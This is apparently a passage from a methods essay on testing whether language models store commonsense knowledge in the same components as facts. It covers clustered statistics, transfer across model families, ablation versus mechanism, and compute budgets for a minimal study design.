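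$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of relations, *m* is the number of prompts per relation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a relation. Take an invented study with seven relations, 30 prompts for each and a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7, so the 210 prompts are worth about 22 independent ones. If accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, not the 3.5 that 210 independent prompts would give.

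Writing more prompts for the same relations hardly helps.

| Relations | Prompts per relation | Total prompts | Worth in independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 210 | 22 |
| 7 | 300 | 2,100 | 23 |
| 21 | 10 | 210 | 57 |
| 70 | 3 | 210 | 131 |

With seven relations and a correlation of 0.3 between prompts from the same relation, the effective sample size cannot exceed 7/0.3, or about 23 independent prompts, however many prompts are used. Spreading the same 210 prompts over 70 relations gives an effective sample size six times that of the original study.

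The correlation between results for prompts that share a relation has to be estimated from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for it automatically. Each relation would count as one observation if all its prompts gave the same result, while each prompt would count as one if the results were unrelated.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should produce a false positive 5% of the time produce one 8% to 12% of the time. For smaller studies, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that only a Bayesian method that explicitly models the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size tested.

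In the earlier example, the drop was 8 points larger for components found on facts than for random ones. With seven relations, that difference could easily be due to which relations the experimenter chose. Testing every set of components on the same prompts would reduce this uncertainty, because the comparison is then within each relation, but it wouldn't make seven relations representative. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

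### From one model to others

A study of one model supports a claim only about that model, even if it tests hundreds of relations. To extend the claim to other models, researchers also have to specify what should correspond in them. This could be a component's function, its position or its relations to other components. Trott adds when the component appears in training and where it lies in the space of weights. In the Pythia models he studied, timing was more consistent than position, and training time alone explained about 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token.

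The transfer ratio is useful here because it doesn't require components to be in the same place in every model. An experimenter can find the fact components of each model separately and then test whether commonsense depends on them to a similar degree in each. The ratio might be about 0.2 in ten models even if the neurons, and perhaps the layers, differ from model to model.

For a claim about transformers in general, the number of model families tested matters more than the number of models, because related models aren't independent cases. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* traced facts in 17 models. LLaMA models resembled GPT models. The DeepSeek model in the main comparison was a version of Qwen trained further on DeepSeek's outputs, and it showed the same early attention effects as the Qwen models. Counting it as separate support for the Qwen result would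 repeat the error of counting prompts instead of relations.

Mixture-of-experts models are an especially important test because many leading models now use this design. A claim about "the middle MLP layers" has no exact equivalent in a model that uses different experts for different tokens. The experts that Bandarkar and colleagues found for factual questions were spread fairly evenly over the layers they searched. These experts were somewhat more common in layers 26 to 40 of GLM-4.5-Air, but Qwen3-30B-A3B showed no such trend. The search left out the first and last few layers, so the results don't rule out a role for those.

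Their method also works only for facts that a model gets right in some languages and wrong in others. Switching off experts had much less effect on questions that the model answered correctly in over 80% of languages. The model may have several routes to the answer for well-known facts, and much commonsense knowledge could be equally robust. A difference between obscure facts and familiar commonsense might then reflect how reliably the model answers questions about each, which is another reason to match them on accuracy.

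### From an effect to a mechanism

A high transfer ratio would show that commonsense knowledge depends on components located using facts, but not what those components do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers too often fail to establish the latter. Their first principle is that every conclusion depends on the measurement method. The next three ask researchers to treat the choice of neurons, heads or circuits as a hypothesis, to distinguish information that is present from information the model uses, and to distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. The last two concern how the roles fit together and what stays the same across conditions.

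They illustrate the gap between effect and role with songbirds. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. Suddenly silencing the region seems to disturb other regions that can function without it. Ablation in a language model can similarly overstate a component's importance, and it can also understate it if later layers compensate for the loss. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that this happens in their models, because switching off experts turned about 4% of wrong answers into right ones.

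To test what a component does, Hu and colleagues recommend stating its supposed role and deriving predictions from it. If some neurons store the colours of fruits, ablating them should make "yellow" less likely for a banana, but the model should still answer with a colour. If it answers with a kind of food or repeats the question, the neurons probably help it process the request. Researchers can test the same prediction for facts. If they ablate the neurons that store capitals, the model should name the wrong city rather than no city.

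Hu and colleagues support their principles with examples from neuroscience and earlier interpretability research, but don't test whether studies that follow these principles reach more reliable conclusions. Still, the problem they describe is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that common methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For a shared pattern, one alternative is that early effects at the subject and late effects at the last word only reflect how information moves through a transformer. Running the same analysis on an untrained model would show how much of the pattern appears without any knowledge.

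### The cost of a full design and a minimum version

An obvious objection is that the full test takes too much compute. Five knowledge types, six formats, 50 relations per type, 30 prompts per relation and three wordings come to 135,000 prompts for each model. Méloux and colleagues note that measuring every connection exactly takes two runs per connection for each prompt. For gemma-2-2b, which has 79,000 connections, 1,000 prompts would need about 158 million runs.

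Approximate methods avoid most of this computation. Wu and colleagues describe one that scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, so 1,000 prompts need about 3,000 passes. However, approximate scores are less accurate. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that a connection's exact score typically varied between prompts by about half its average, while approximate scores often varied by more than their average. A reasonable compromise is to choose candidates with the approximation and then actually ablate the selected set, which takes only one run per prompt.

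Writing the material is harder to speed up. Someone has to find enough relations, check which answers are valid and make sure paraphrases keep the meaning. Language models can draft prompts, but people have to check the drafts, as the questionable items in Gupta and colleagues' probe set show.

A minimal version could compare facts and commonsense in completion and true/false formats, using two models from different families. It would need about 24 matched relations per type, half for the search and half for testing. With ten prompts per relation in each combination of two wordings and two formats, that makes 1,920 prompts. The searches would take about 2,900 passes per model. Testing the unablated model, the eight sets of components (one for each type, format and wording) and 20 random sets would take about 28,000 more. This is a modest amount of computation for models with a few billion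 parameters.

At a within-relation correlation of 0.3, the 12 test relations for each type would provide about as much information as 32 independent prompts in each format and wording. This is still a small sample, so it needs the Bayesian analysis. The test could detect a large difference, such as a ratio of 0.9 between groups of facts and 0.2 from facts to commonsense, but not a small one. It also could not support a claim about bias, grammar or rules.

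A laboratory that can't do even this could fine-tune GPT-2 XL to judge encyclopedic facts as true or false and then trace the model. The commonsense experiment by Gupta and colleagues did not include this condition.
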